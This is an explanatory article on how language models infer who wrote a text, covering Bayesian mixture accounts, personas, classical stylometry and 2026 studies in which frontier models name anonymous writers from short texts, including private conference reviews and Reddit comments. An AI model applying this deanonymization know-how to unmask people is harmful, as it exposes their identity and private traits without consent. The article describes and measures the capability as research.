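# How language models infer who wrote a text, and how that inference changes what they do

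## What does it mean for a language model to infer an author?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its units are actually tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all of the probability on "Paris". To generate text, software draws a word using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the text is as long as needed.

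Developers make these models in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the numbers inside a neural network until it predicts a vast collection of human writing, including books, news, code and forum arguments, as well as possible. The result is a base model, which only predicts text. If you ask it a question, it may produce an answer, but it may also produce nine more questions, because many documents that contain one question are lists of questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the replies they prefer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this process.

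Pre-training teaches a model only to predict the next word, but different people write different next words, so working out who is writing improves the prediction. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a sentence that introduces the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some idea of what else a person who believed this would believe, however false and rare the belief. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, isolated the effect by training separate copies of GPT-2, a small, early language model, from scratch on one author each. Each copy predicted its own author's unseen text more accurately than other people's. Prediction can therefore be used for stylometry, the measurement of writing style, and for authorship attribution, which means deciding who wrote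 a text. *Truesight*, an online proposal for a test of such abilities, calls the writer the strongest predictor of what comes next. That is probably too strong for most single words, because they depend so much on grammar and subject matter.

The latent author of a text is the writer, or kind of writer, who best explains it but is not named in it. An author cue is anything in the context that is evidence about the writer, such as a spelling habit, an arithmetic mistake, or a claim to hold a doctorate. The most direct cue is a byline, an explicit statement of who wrote a text or where it appeared.

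"Inferring an author" may mean either that a model can tell who wrote a text or that this information changes what the model produces. People often confuse these two meanings. A model might identify a novelist from a single paragraph and still reply exactly as it would to anyone else's.

### The mixture formula

Suppose that writers come in a list of types, and that a predictor has no certain knowledge of which type wrote the text so far. Its best prediction is a weighted average over the list:

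P(next word | context) = Σₐ P(next word | author a, context) × P(author a | context)

The probability of a word at a given point in a text is a weighted average, over possible authors, of the probability that each would write it there. Each author's weight, P(author a | context), is the posterior, the probability that this author is the one writing given the text so far. It starts from a prior, which is how common such writers are in general, and shifts with each cue. How far it shifts depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the cue is under one author than under another.

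In an invented example, one writer in ten on a technical forum is an expert. Experts answer a certain kind of question correctly 95% of the time, and everyone else does so 60% of the time. With no clue about the writer, the formula gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.635, so text sampled from the predictor will be right 63.5% of the time. If the post has a byline that is 20 times more probable on an expert's post than on anyone else's, the odds that the writer is an expert rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a posterior probability of 20/29, or about 69%. Expected accuracy then rises to 0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.60, or about 84%.

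The predictor gained no knowledge of the subject between those two figures. It already had the expert's answer but gave it too little weight.

Mistakes are cues too. In the same invented forum, a wrong answer is eight times more probable from a non-expert (40% against 5%). If the post with the impressive byline already contains one error, the odds that an expert wrote it fall from 20:9 to 20:72, and expected accuracy drops to about 68%. That single error cancels most of the byline's effect. Correct answers count for much less because non-experts also get many right, so it takes six or seven in a row to match the byline. Since the model's own output joins the context, one error sampled by chance can lower the quality of everything after it.

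The 63.5% figure assumes that the software draws words at random in proportion to their probability. If the software instead always takes the most probable word, it gives the right answer every time in this example, with or without the byline, because the right answer always has more than half of the probability. Under that rule, a cue matters only if it changes which answer is most probable. So the formula alone does not guarantee that a flattering byline will improve a real model's answers.

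How much does a model stand to gain in training from getting the writer right? Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, work out the accounts for a simplified world in which each document comes from one of D hidden "topics", a topic being nothing more than a fixed set of word frequencies. Training penalizes a model by the loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the word that actually came. For the best possible predictor the loss splits in two:

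loss = average entropy of the sources + average divergence of the mixture from the true source

The entropy term is the loss of an oracle, a predictor that is given the source, and no predictor can get below it. The divergence term is the extra loss from not having the source. On the invented forum, with each answer scored as right or wrong, the loss without any cue is 0.656 (in natural logarithms) and the oracle's is 0.626, so not knowing the writer raises the loss by just under 5%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the experts' posts, where identifying the writer would cut the loss from 0.48 to 0.20, so recognizing a writer helps much more when the writer is unusual.

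In Cagnetta and Christensen's setting, the penalty for not knowing the source also shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, because the posterior probability of any wrong source decays exponentially. The amount of text needed to identify the right source grows only with the logarithm of D, the number of candidates, so doubling D adds a fixed amount. Real writers resemble one another far more than randomly drawn topics do, so each word they write provides less evidence of who they are.

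### From hidden concepts to simulated characters

The formula comes from ordinary probability theory and is much older than language models. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed it as an explanation for in-context learning in GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without further training. For example, if the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In their account, training documents are coherent because each has a hidden concept, such as the order of name, nationality and occupation in short biographies. A model has to infer the concept to continue such a document, and the examples in a prompt are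 evidence for one concept over others.

Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction becomes optimal as examples accumulate, provided that the right concept differs enough from the others and that the model fits its training distribution exactly. No real model meets the second condition, so they also trained small networks on synthetic text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The networks could not learn from examples when their training text held only one concept, or when the examples came from a concept absent from training. The concepts were patterns of transition between hidden states, not people. The mathematics also applies to writers, because a writer stays constant through a document too, but the experiments did not test this.

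Theorists still use this picture. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats a document as generated by first drawing a hidden context and then drawing the words. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy settings to large models.

Andreas replaced the concepts in Xie and colleagues' account with people. Andreas claimed that models, while predicting text, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it, and that these representations then shape what the models write. To illustrate both claims, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia. Contributors of type A believe one set of propositions, type B another, and type O everything in both sets, including contradictions. A single, unidentified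 contributor writes each article. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them.

That encyclopedia contradicts itself as a whole, but the model learned to write like its individual contributors instead of contradicting itself in every article. Of the articles sampled from the model, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% a type B author, and 36% only a type O author, close to the equal thirds in the training data. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's state at the fifth token. Andreas then set the model's starting state to the average for type A articles, and it produced type A propositions 89% of the time. This is closely related to steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior.

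The toy world is a favorable test of the theory because it has only three types of author, their beliefs differ sharply, and the model has very little else to learn. Andreas concedes that real models do not infer their authors this cleanly.

A few months earlier, the pseudonymous writer janus had proposed terms for much the same idea in *Simulators* (2022), an essay on the online forum LessWrong. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters whose words it generates simulacra. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds adopted both terms in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They argue that a base model produces a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, which narrows as the text grows, and that the model never commits to a single character.

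Shanahan and colleagues compare this to the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chat program asked to "think of" an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without picking one. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the program may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. In the formula's terms, the posterior has narrowed but still covers more than one object, and each regenerated reply is a new sample from it. Shanahan and colleagues had base models in mind, and considered it unclear how far this picture applies after post-training.

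### Four roles in one conversation

A base model continuing a magazine article has one writer to infer, but a chat can involve four. For example, a nurse might paste half of an economist's article into a chat window and type "You are a lawyer. Finish this."

| Role | In the example | What a cue about it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the text to continue | The economist | The style, opinions and knowledge in the continuation |
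| User who writes the request | The nurse | The level, tone or content of the reply |
| Persona assigned by instruction | The lawyer | The voice and apparent expertise of the reply |
| Assistant persona | The model's default character | How the model replies when nobody assigns it another role |

A persona is a character with stable traits in whose voice a model writes, and an instruction such as "You are a lawyer" is a persona prompt. The Assistant persona is the default character that post-training gives a chat model. Marks and colleagues argue that this persona is as distinct from the network that produces its lines as a character is from a novelist, and their persona selection model is a theory of post-training based on that distinction. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* adds that the model infers even the assistant's persona from context, so earlier behavior in a conversation can change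 it.

An experiment by G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, separates some of these roles. G. had one chat model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, summarize news articles under 22 persona prompts, from librarian to dragon, and then asked it under each persona whether it had written a given summary. In its default Assistant role, the model claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. As a pirate it claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. The network was the same throughout, so the answer to "did you write this?" depended on the persona. For the more distinctive personas, the claims tracked how much less uncertain the model was about a text in that persona than in its Assistant role. G. interprets this as an implicit likelihood-ratio test in which the Assistant is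 always the alternative. The evidence is correlational, and G. did not identify the circuits that would confirm this interpretation.

Characters complicate this inference further, because authors write about people who know less than they do. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model's continuation had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When it said Pat had never seen the demonstration, Pat expected the ball to land first, and the narrator then explained why this was wrong. A model assigned an ignorant persona may therefore write as an ignorant person would, or as an informed author depicting one.

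### Naming an author and conditioning on one

A language model conditions on an author when its next-word probabilities shift as the mixture formula requires, with the posterior over authors as the weights. It names an author when it reports that posterior in a statement about who wrote the text, such as a name, a profession or a native language. The network trained on the encyclopedia could condition on the contributors but could not name them, because its training text consisted of propositions and contained no words for types of author.

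Chat models widen the gap between identifying a writer and responding differently because of who the writer is. *Truesight* points out that post-training may have taught a model that speculating about a stranger's background is rude. If so, a polite refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks the information. The paper proposes making the model choose among fixed options, or reading off the probabilities it gives to each. A chat model can also name an essayist correctly and then discuss the essay in the same Assistant voice it uses for everyone. High scores on identifying writers therefore don't show whether a writer's identity affects the model's other output, and a model that changes its style in response to a byline may still be unable to pick the writer from several candidates without one.

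### Must there be an author inside the model?

The main doubt about this account is that the formula describes only outputs. Any program that produces the right probabilities satisfies it, whether or not anything inside the program corresponds to an author. Shanahan and colleagues recognized this problem and didn't take a side. They write about simulacra without claiming that a model explicitly represents them.

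Cagnetta and Christensen illustrate the doubt, because in their simplified world two quite different strategies predict well. A specialized predictor stores every topic from its training and applies the mixture formula to them. An in-context predictor stores no topics. It estimates each word's probability by counting how often the word has occurred in the document so far, adding one, and dividing by the number of words read plus the vocabulary size. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on documents of 128 words from a vocabulary of 64. The network matched the specialized predictor when the training data had 32 topics, and the in-context predictor when it had 8,192.

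Which of them the model uses depends on the amount of training data. According to their theory, the model uses the stored list only once the number of words in training far exceeds the number of quantities needed to describe the sources, which is roughly the number of topics times the vocabulary size. Until then, it uses the counting rule if there are enough topics.

The counting rule is as Bayesian as the list, because it gives the best prediction for a reader who starts out regarding every possible set of word frequencies as equally likely. A network that uses it adapts to an unfamiliar writer's habits from the text alone, without a stored catalog of writers. Large models may well do some of both, using something like a stored portrait for people who left a great deal of text and adapting quickly to everyone else. This is a conjecture based on one-layer networks and documents without word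 order, and real prose could give different results.

The two strategies do give different results on unfamiliar writers. On a topic outside its training data, the network trained on 32 topics predicted worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary, because it could assign weight only to sources that had not written the document. Tests on familiar writers alone could miss this difference. Researchers can also use probes to look for information about the author inside a network, and steering to check whether the network uses it, as Andreas did for three imaginary kinds of encyclopedist.

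## How does authorship-attribution research identify a writer?

People worked out who wrote unsigned texts long before language models existed, and their statistical methods compare likelihoods much as the mixture formula does. The problem has three versions. In closed-list attribution, a researcher has writing samples from several candidates and assumes that one of them wrote the text. In open-world attribution, the author could be anyone, so "none of these" has to be a possible answer. In verification, the researcher has two texts and tries to determine whether the same person wrote both.

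A closed list of candidates is the easiest case, because the researcher only has to find the one who fits best, even if none fits well. Verification requires some idea of how other people write, since two texts may resemble each other only because both are ordinary. A language model reading an unsigned text faces the open-world case, but the best-known results in the field come from closed lists.

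### Counting words in the Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published 77 unsigned newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Lists attributed to Hamilton and Madison disagree about which of them wrote 12 of the essays. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) used the dispute to test statistical methods, and they published the full study as a book the next year. The two men's styles were very close. Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59.

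Mosteller and Wallace relied mainly on function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that hold a sentence together. A writer uses words like "by" and "to" at a fairly steady rate from one subject to the next, while the frequency of a word like "war" mostly depends on whether the essay is about armies or voting. A simpler analysis in the same paper shows how much this matters. Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted words using half of the essays of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. For a group made up mostly of common function words, the gap between the two men's average scores shrank from 3.5 standard deviations in the first half to 2.5 in the second. For the words they had judged most likely to depend on the subject, it shrank from 1.3 to 0.3.

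The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about 1/6 of a time, or once in six thousand. To turn a count into evidence, suppose that each man's uses of the word follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If an essay of w thousand words contains "upon" x times, the likelihood ratio is

P(x | Hamilton) / P(x | Madison) = (μH / μM)^x × e^(−w(μH − μM))

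where μH and μM are the two rates per thousand words. In 2,000 words, Hamilton would use "upon" six times on average and Madison a third of a time.

| Uses of "upon" in 2,000 words | Probability if Hamilton wrote it | Probability if Madison wrote it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.72 | 289 to 1 for Madison |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.24 | 16 to 1 for Madison |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 1.1 to 1 for Hamilton |
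| 3 | 0.089 | 0.0044 | 20 to 1 for Hamilton |

Each additional "upon" multiplies the odds for Hamilton by 18, and the word's absence is strong evidence for Madison. A single "upon" had a similar effect in Mosteller and Wallace's actual analysis. The newspaper version of essay No. 58 contains an "upon" that is missing from the later edition they used, and restoring it cuts the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16.

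In the main study, Mosteller and Wallace estimated word rates from about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, then combined the evidence from 30 words by multiplying the likelihood ratios. The results favored Madison for all 12 essays. Under one typical set of assumptions, the odds exceeded a million to one for nine of them. The weakest case was No. 55, at 80 to 1 after corrections. Mosteller and Wallace were surprised that a handful of very common words, including "to", "of" and "by", contributed more evidence than "upon" did.

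The direction of these odds is much more trustworthy than their size. Multiplying the ratios assumes that words occur independently of one another, and Nerbonne (2007) points out in *The Exact Analysis of Text* that they generally don't. Mosteller and Wallace checked for this and corrected their odds, but the choice of distribution mattered even more. When they replaced the Poisson with a distribution that lets an author's rate of using a word vary between essays, the odds on one essay known to be Hamilton's changed by a factor of 22,000. Once they allowed for blunders and heavy editing, they thought that even thousands to one might be too high. A language model's posterior over authors could likewise favor the right writer with far too much confidence.

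### Burrows's Delta

Since 2002, many literary scholars have used a simpler measure that John Burrows proposed, known as Delta. It starts from the most frequent words in a collection of texts. For each word i, the researcher converts the frequency f in a text into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the collection's average:

zᵢ = (fᵢ − meanᵢ) / standard deviationᵢ

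*A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* gives the definition as the mean of the absolute differences between these scores. For n words, that is

Δ(text, author) = (1/n) × Σᵢ |zᵢ(text) − zᵢ(author)|

Delta measures how much a text's use of common words differs from a candidate's, and the candidate with the smallest Delta is the best match. Suppose a word averages 40 uses per thousand across the collection, with a standard deviation of 5. If the disputed text has 45 and the candidate averages 38, the z-scores are 1 and −0.4, and the word adds their difference, 1.4, to the sum. A word a hundred times rarer could add just as much, because z-scores put all words on the same scale.

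The formula is closely related to the Federalist calculation, although it contains no probabilities. If each z-score scatters around the author's average according to a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with the same width for every word and author, the text is most probable under the candidate with the smallest Delta. In *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017) found that the useful information lies mainly in the overall pattern of which common words a writer uses more or less than others do, and less in the size of the deviations or in any particular word.

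### Giving the text to the author whose model predicts it best

A language model can replace the word counts. If a researcher has a predictor for each candidate, the score for a candidate is

log P(text | author) = Σₜ log P(wordₜ | earlier words, author)

and the text goes to the author with the highest total. Every word now counts, in its context, and nobody has to decide in advance which ones matter.

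Stropkay and colleagues built predictors of this kind by training a separate network on each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Mark Twain and Herman Melville. Each network had 643,041 tokens of training text, and one book by each novelist was held out for testing. Over ten repetitions with different samples, the method matched every held-out book to the right author. They also tested the 15th Oz book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name but which scholars now credit to Ruth Plumly Thompson. The network trained on Thompson predicted it better than the one trained on Baum. Both networks also identified their own author's books set outside Oz, so they weren't relying only on the Oz setting.

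This is a strong result on an easy version of the problem, with eight candidates and whole books to judge. The study also complicates the preference for function words, because when Stropkay and colleagues masked all of them and retrained the networks, the networks still reliably distinguished six of the eight authors. Networks trained on function words alone distinguished five, and those trained on parts of speech alone distinguished three. All three versions did worse than networks trained on the full text.

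In *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024) used an existing language model without further training. They gave it a sample of one candidate's writing, then the words "Here is the text from the same author:", then the unsigned text, and recorded the probability the model assigned to the unsigned text. They repeated this for every candidate and chose the one whose sample produced the highest probability. In one of their examples, a film review had a log-probability of −958.41 after one reviewer's sample and −964.51 after another's. The difference of 6.1 means the model found the review about 446 times as probable after the first reviewer's sample as after the second's.

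Llama-3-70B, given one sample from each of ten candidates, identified the author correctly in 85% of 100 tests on film reviews and 82% on blogs, where guessing would score 10%. With 50 candidates for the reviews, its accuracy was 76%. Base models did better than the chat versions made from them. For instance, Llama-3-8B scored 82% on the reviews, but its chat version scored only 69%.

Hu and colleagues also asked chat models directly which candidate had written a text. The chat version of Llama-3-70B scored 79% on the reviews when they compared its probabilities and 31% when they asked it, so the model had information about the writers that its answers mostly didn't reflect. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a direct question puts all ten samples in a single prompt, and these models are now more than two years old. Even so, the results measure a gap between how well a model conditions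 on an author and how well it names one.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses likelihoods to identify the language model, rather than the person, that wrote a text. Its method, ATLAS, uses a base network with frozen weights and a small trained add-on for each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). Each add-on is trained only to predict text from its own family. To attribute a passage, ATLAS compares the five predictions token by token and limits how much any single token can count. In the Federalist study, the more flexible distribution similarly kept a few unusually frequent words from dominating the odds.

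Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on the oldest of four versions from each family, using news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews. The texts were about 90 to 220 words long.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of text, same versions | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New kinds of text | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Newer versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Both new | 74.3% | 65.3% |

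The models wrote the new kinds of text (patents and answers to technical questions) under persona prompts, but these evidently did little to hide the model family. Newer versions were harder to identify. Almost any trained method looks perfect on familiar material, so the first row is weak evidence of how well a method will work in practice.

### What leads attribution astray

The oldest problem is mistaking topic for style. If one candidate writes about whaling and another about country balls, a method can separate them perfectly by topic alone, but it will fail when the first writes about a ball. Schmidt, Gorovaia and Yamshchikov (2024), in *Sui Generis*, tested chat models on pairs of passages from early Christian sermons in Latin, whose writers share much of their subject matter. GPT-4o correctly judged whether the same person had written both passages 78% of the time, against 50% for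 guessing, but similar content easily misled the models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 70% when it was told to ignore the topic.

Relying on topic is reasonable for a model predicting the next word, since a text about whales will probably go on mentioning them. It becomes a problem when someone treats the model's guess about the writer as a finding about that person. A model may infer that the writer is a physicist purely from the physics vocabulary, and a keyword search would have worked as well.

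Short texts contain little of the evidence that traditional methods use. In a passage of 200 words, the absence of "upon" favors Madison by only 1.8 to 1, compared with 289 to 1 in an essay ten times as long. Schmidt and colleagues report that older machine-learning methods often needed about 1,000 words. Language models need fewer. In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained models to attribute single sentences of 20 to 50 words to one of 27 novelists. The two best models were right more than half the time, compared with under 4% for guessing. Both common and uncommon words helped, and so did word order, which a word count ignores. A model could therefore infer something about who wrote a user's two-line request, but the posterior should usually stay close to the prior unless the request contains something quite distinctive.

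Hicke and Mimno's models were also less accurate on sentences from novels that were not in their training data. The two best models identified the author of roughly one such sentence in four, about 6.5 times the rate of guessing. Some of what looked like an author's style was therefore the style of one book. A change of genre can reduce accuracy further, but it doesn't always. The Federalist method still worked on Hamilton's and Madison's other political essays, although its least certain results were among them. Most of what a language model has learned about a particular person's writing may come from articles or books, so it may fail to recognize the same person in a hurried chat message.

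Deliberate imitation can falsify the stylistic evidence that attribution relies on. Nerbonne reports some optimism among scholars that habits with common words are too unconscious for forgers to fake. That may be true of human forgers, but language models can copy such habits. Ko and colleagues tested six "distilled" models, which other developers had trained on the outputs of GPT, Claude or Gemini. ATLAS matched all six to the right teacher, assigning between 63% and 94% of each one's texts to the teacher's family. This is useful for tracing distillation, but it shows that likelihood identifies where a style came from, which may not be who produced the text. Similarly, a language model that reads a good pastiche of an expert may guess the writer wrong and still predict the next sentence correctly, at least until the imitator needs knowledge that only the expert has.

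Finally, the true author may not be on the list. *The Twelve Disputed 'Federalist' Papers* argues that many, and perhaps all, of the 12 essays were collaborations, a possibility that a choice between Hamilton and Madison leaves out. Mosteller and Wallace thought it unlikely that Madison had heavily revised Hamilton's drafts. But they found a third writer's work in No. 20, one of three essays that Hamilton and Madison wrote jointly, because Madison seems to have borrowed much of it from Sir William Temple. More recently, Ko and colleagues gave ATLAS texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, with only GPT, Claude and Gemini as candidates, and it assigned 94% of them to Claude.

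One remedy is to reject texts that no candidate explains better than a general model. Ko and colleagues used this rule and rejected 68% and 75% of the texts from two models with no reported link to the three families, but almost none of MiniMax's. Long candidate lists are a separate problem. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) gave chat models only the labels of anonymous bloggers, with no writing samples. The best model's accuracy fell from 43% with three candidates to 8% with 15, barely above guessing. A name is useful only if the model has learned how that person writes. When a language model names an author for an obscure person's text, it may well be naming a more famous writer with a similar style.

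### From identifying a writer to writing like one

Attribution research shows that a text contains plenty of information about its author, though each common word, rarer word or word-order pattern carries only a little of it. The likelihood scores used in this research are also the ones that the mixture formula combines with the priors to give the posterior.

In these experiments, however, software outside the network compares the possible authors. Each of Stropkay and colleagues' eight networks had learned from only one novelist. Ko and colleagues ran five add-ons separately and compared the results, as Hu and colleagues did with ten prompts. A model in ordinary use reads a text once. If the mixture formula describes what it does, it must compare possible authors implicitly during that single reading, and none of the three studies tested for this.

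Hu and colleagues come closest, because they used a single, unmodified model. The probabilities it assigned to a review changed depending on who had written the sample before it, and a model writes by drawing from these same kinds of probabilities. When they removed the sentence announcing a text by the same author, accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, which suggests that the claim of shared authorship mattered. The sentence may also have helped by marking where one review ended and the next began. The method also does not separate a reviewer's style from a liking for certain kinds of film.

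The shift can also be very small. The review in their example is roughly 320 words long, so a likelihood ratio of 446 to 1 means that each word was, on average, about 2% more probable after the right reviewer's sample than after the other's. That is enough to identify the writer over a whole review, but a reader might never notice a shift of that size in a review the model wrote itself.

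## How well can current models tell who wrote a text?

*Language Models Model Us* recounts an early test in which janus, the writer of *Simulators*, gave the base version of GPT-4 an unsigned forum comment of about 300 words, added "- comment by", and checked which names the model predicted next. The model assigned a probability of 92% to "gwern", the pen name of the prolific writer who had written the comment. After a comment by another forum member, it assigned only 6% to the right name, but that was about 1,100 times the probability it assigned to the same name after someone else's comment. The second comment was also strong evidence of who wrote it, but the prior probability of that name was very low.

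janus calls this ability "truesight". The term covers inferring anything about a writer from a text, up to and including a name. Gwern was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on that forum, and the subject alone pointed to its members.

Most people have published far less, so *Language Models Model Us* tested what a model could infer about strangers. GPT-3.5 read an average of 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles written in 2012. It got the writer's gender right 86% of the time, ethnicity 82% and college education 79%, against baselines of 50%, 60% and 56%. On sexual orientation it was right 67% of the time, well below the 93% baseline, so it must have labeled many straight people as gay or bisexual. Deleting profiles that contained explicitly gendered words barely changed the result for gender. The article cites *Beyond Memorization* by Staab and colleagues (2023),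 which ran similar tests on Reddit posts and found that larger models were more accurate. These results don't show that a model answers men and women differently.

### Reports from individual writers

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper described a test from April 2026. Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series into Claude Opus 4.7, and the model named Piper as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Opus 4.7 also named Piper from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay written 15 years earlier and a fantasy novel, though the novel took about 500 words. Piper got the same result through the API, which lets software call a model directly, and a friend got it on another computer, so it's unlikely that the model relied on account information.

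The model failed on friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names, but some of its wrong guesses came close. For one friend's messages in a private chat channel, it named two other members of the channel, one of whom was Piper. Piper concluded that people pick up writing habits from their social circle. A reader suggested instead that the model had learned that Piper likes to play this guessing game, which would make Piper a more likely guess whenever someone asks it to play. Both explanations fit these wrong guesses.

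In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens, a much less famous writer, got Opus 4.7 to name him from two paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, though he had written almost nothing about jiu-jitsu in public. But the success rate fell from about 90% one day to about 15% the next, and several other people who tried the experiment failed to reproduce it. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, users reported that it refused such requests much more often. One user whom Opus 4.7 had often identified said Opus 4.8 never did. Another got a correct answer from one text, but with a different text had to argue with the model for four turns before it produced 20 names, all wrong.

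People who see their own name appear are also more likely to write about it than people who don't, so these reports show that the ability exists but not how common it is.

### Naming a writer without a list of candidates

The best evidence so far comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026), in which Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave five models 18,677 texts by people, one at a time. In the prompt, they asked which human author wrote the text and told the model to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, name the deciding factors, and finish with a confidence level and a single name. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing.

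A model could pass such a test by remembering the text and its byline, so Desai and colleagues used two kinds of text that rule this out. The first was private text, including 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a major machine-learning conference, which never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Only one member of the team, who had been a program chair of the conference, handled these reviews. Six volunteers, four of whom were co-authors, contributed another 398 reviews. The second kind consisted of journal reviews, research papers, stories and Reddit comments that appeared online after September 22, 2026, later than any of the models' knowledge cutoffs.

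| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% | 5% |
| Volunteers' reviews (398) | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 3% |
| Published journal reviews (789) | 39% | 28% | 31% | 24% | 10% |
| Language-technology papers (90) | 57% | 43% | 40% | 29% | 10% |
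| Stories (206) | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% | 2% |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The rows for journal reviews and papers leave out texts that Pangram, a commercial detector, labels as AI-written. That removes about half of the journal reviews, and the models named the right person for only 1% to 4% of the removed reviews. For papers, naming any one author counts as correct, which makes that row easier than the others.

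Since the author could be anyone, random guessing would score close to zero. Two years earlier, in Hu and colleagues' tests, a chat model given ten writing samples picked the right reviewer 31% of the time. Fable 5.2 now does better on the ICML reviews without any samples. The two tests used different texts, and machine-learning researchers are probably among the people whose writing these models recognize best, so the ICML result is weak evidence about reviewers in general.

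### Which writers a model recognizes

Accuracy varies widely from writer to writer. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 2% of comments by people who had not posted in the same community during an earlier 12-month period, 13% by those with 1 to 50 posts, and 69% by those with more than 500. It named the right user for 79% of comments in a community about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. For fiction, it correctly attributed 4% of stories by writers without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and every story by writers whose books had more than 10,000 ratings there.

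Desai and colleagues found a simpler predictor. They gave a model only a person's name or username, asked it to rate how familiar the name was from 0 to 3, and averaged two answers. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its successes better than the users' posting activity did. One model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy, so the ratings probably reflect how much of a person's writing is online, not only the quirks of one model.

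This fits the idea that models keep a stored portrait of writers who are common in the training data, as Cagnetta and Christensen's toy experiments suggested. Naming tests can't detect the other strategy, adapting to an unfamiliar style, so a model that fails to name someone may still have learned a lot about how the person writes.

More reasoning helps models identify mainly those writers who are slightly familiar to them. Current models can reason at length before they answer, and users can set how much. Desai and colleagues varied this setting on 442 Reddit comments. When Fable 5.2 went from its lowest setting to its highest, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on commenters it rated slightly familiar. It stayed near 90% on those it knew very well and rose only from zero to 8% on unfamiliar ones. The slightly familiar group contained just 19 accounts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.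 However, the other two Claude and Gemini models in the comparison also gained most on this group. The extra reasoning seems to help a model retrieve information it learned only weakly, much as it does with obscure facts.

Fable 5.2 also did better on longer stories, naming the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Each group had only about 30 stories, and the longer ones may come from better-known writers. A model can need much less text when the writer is very familiar, as Piper's 125 words show.

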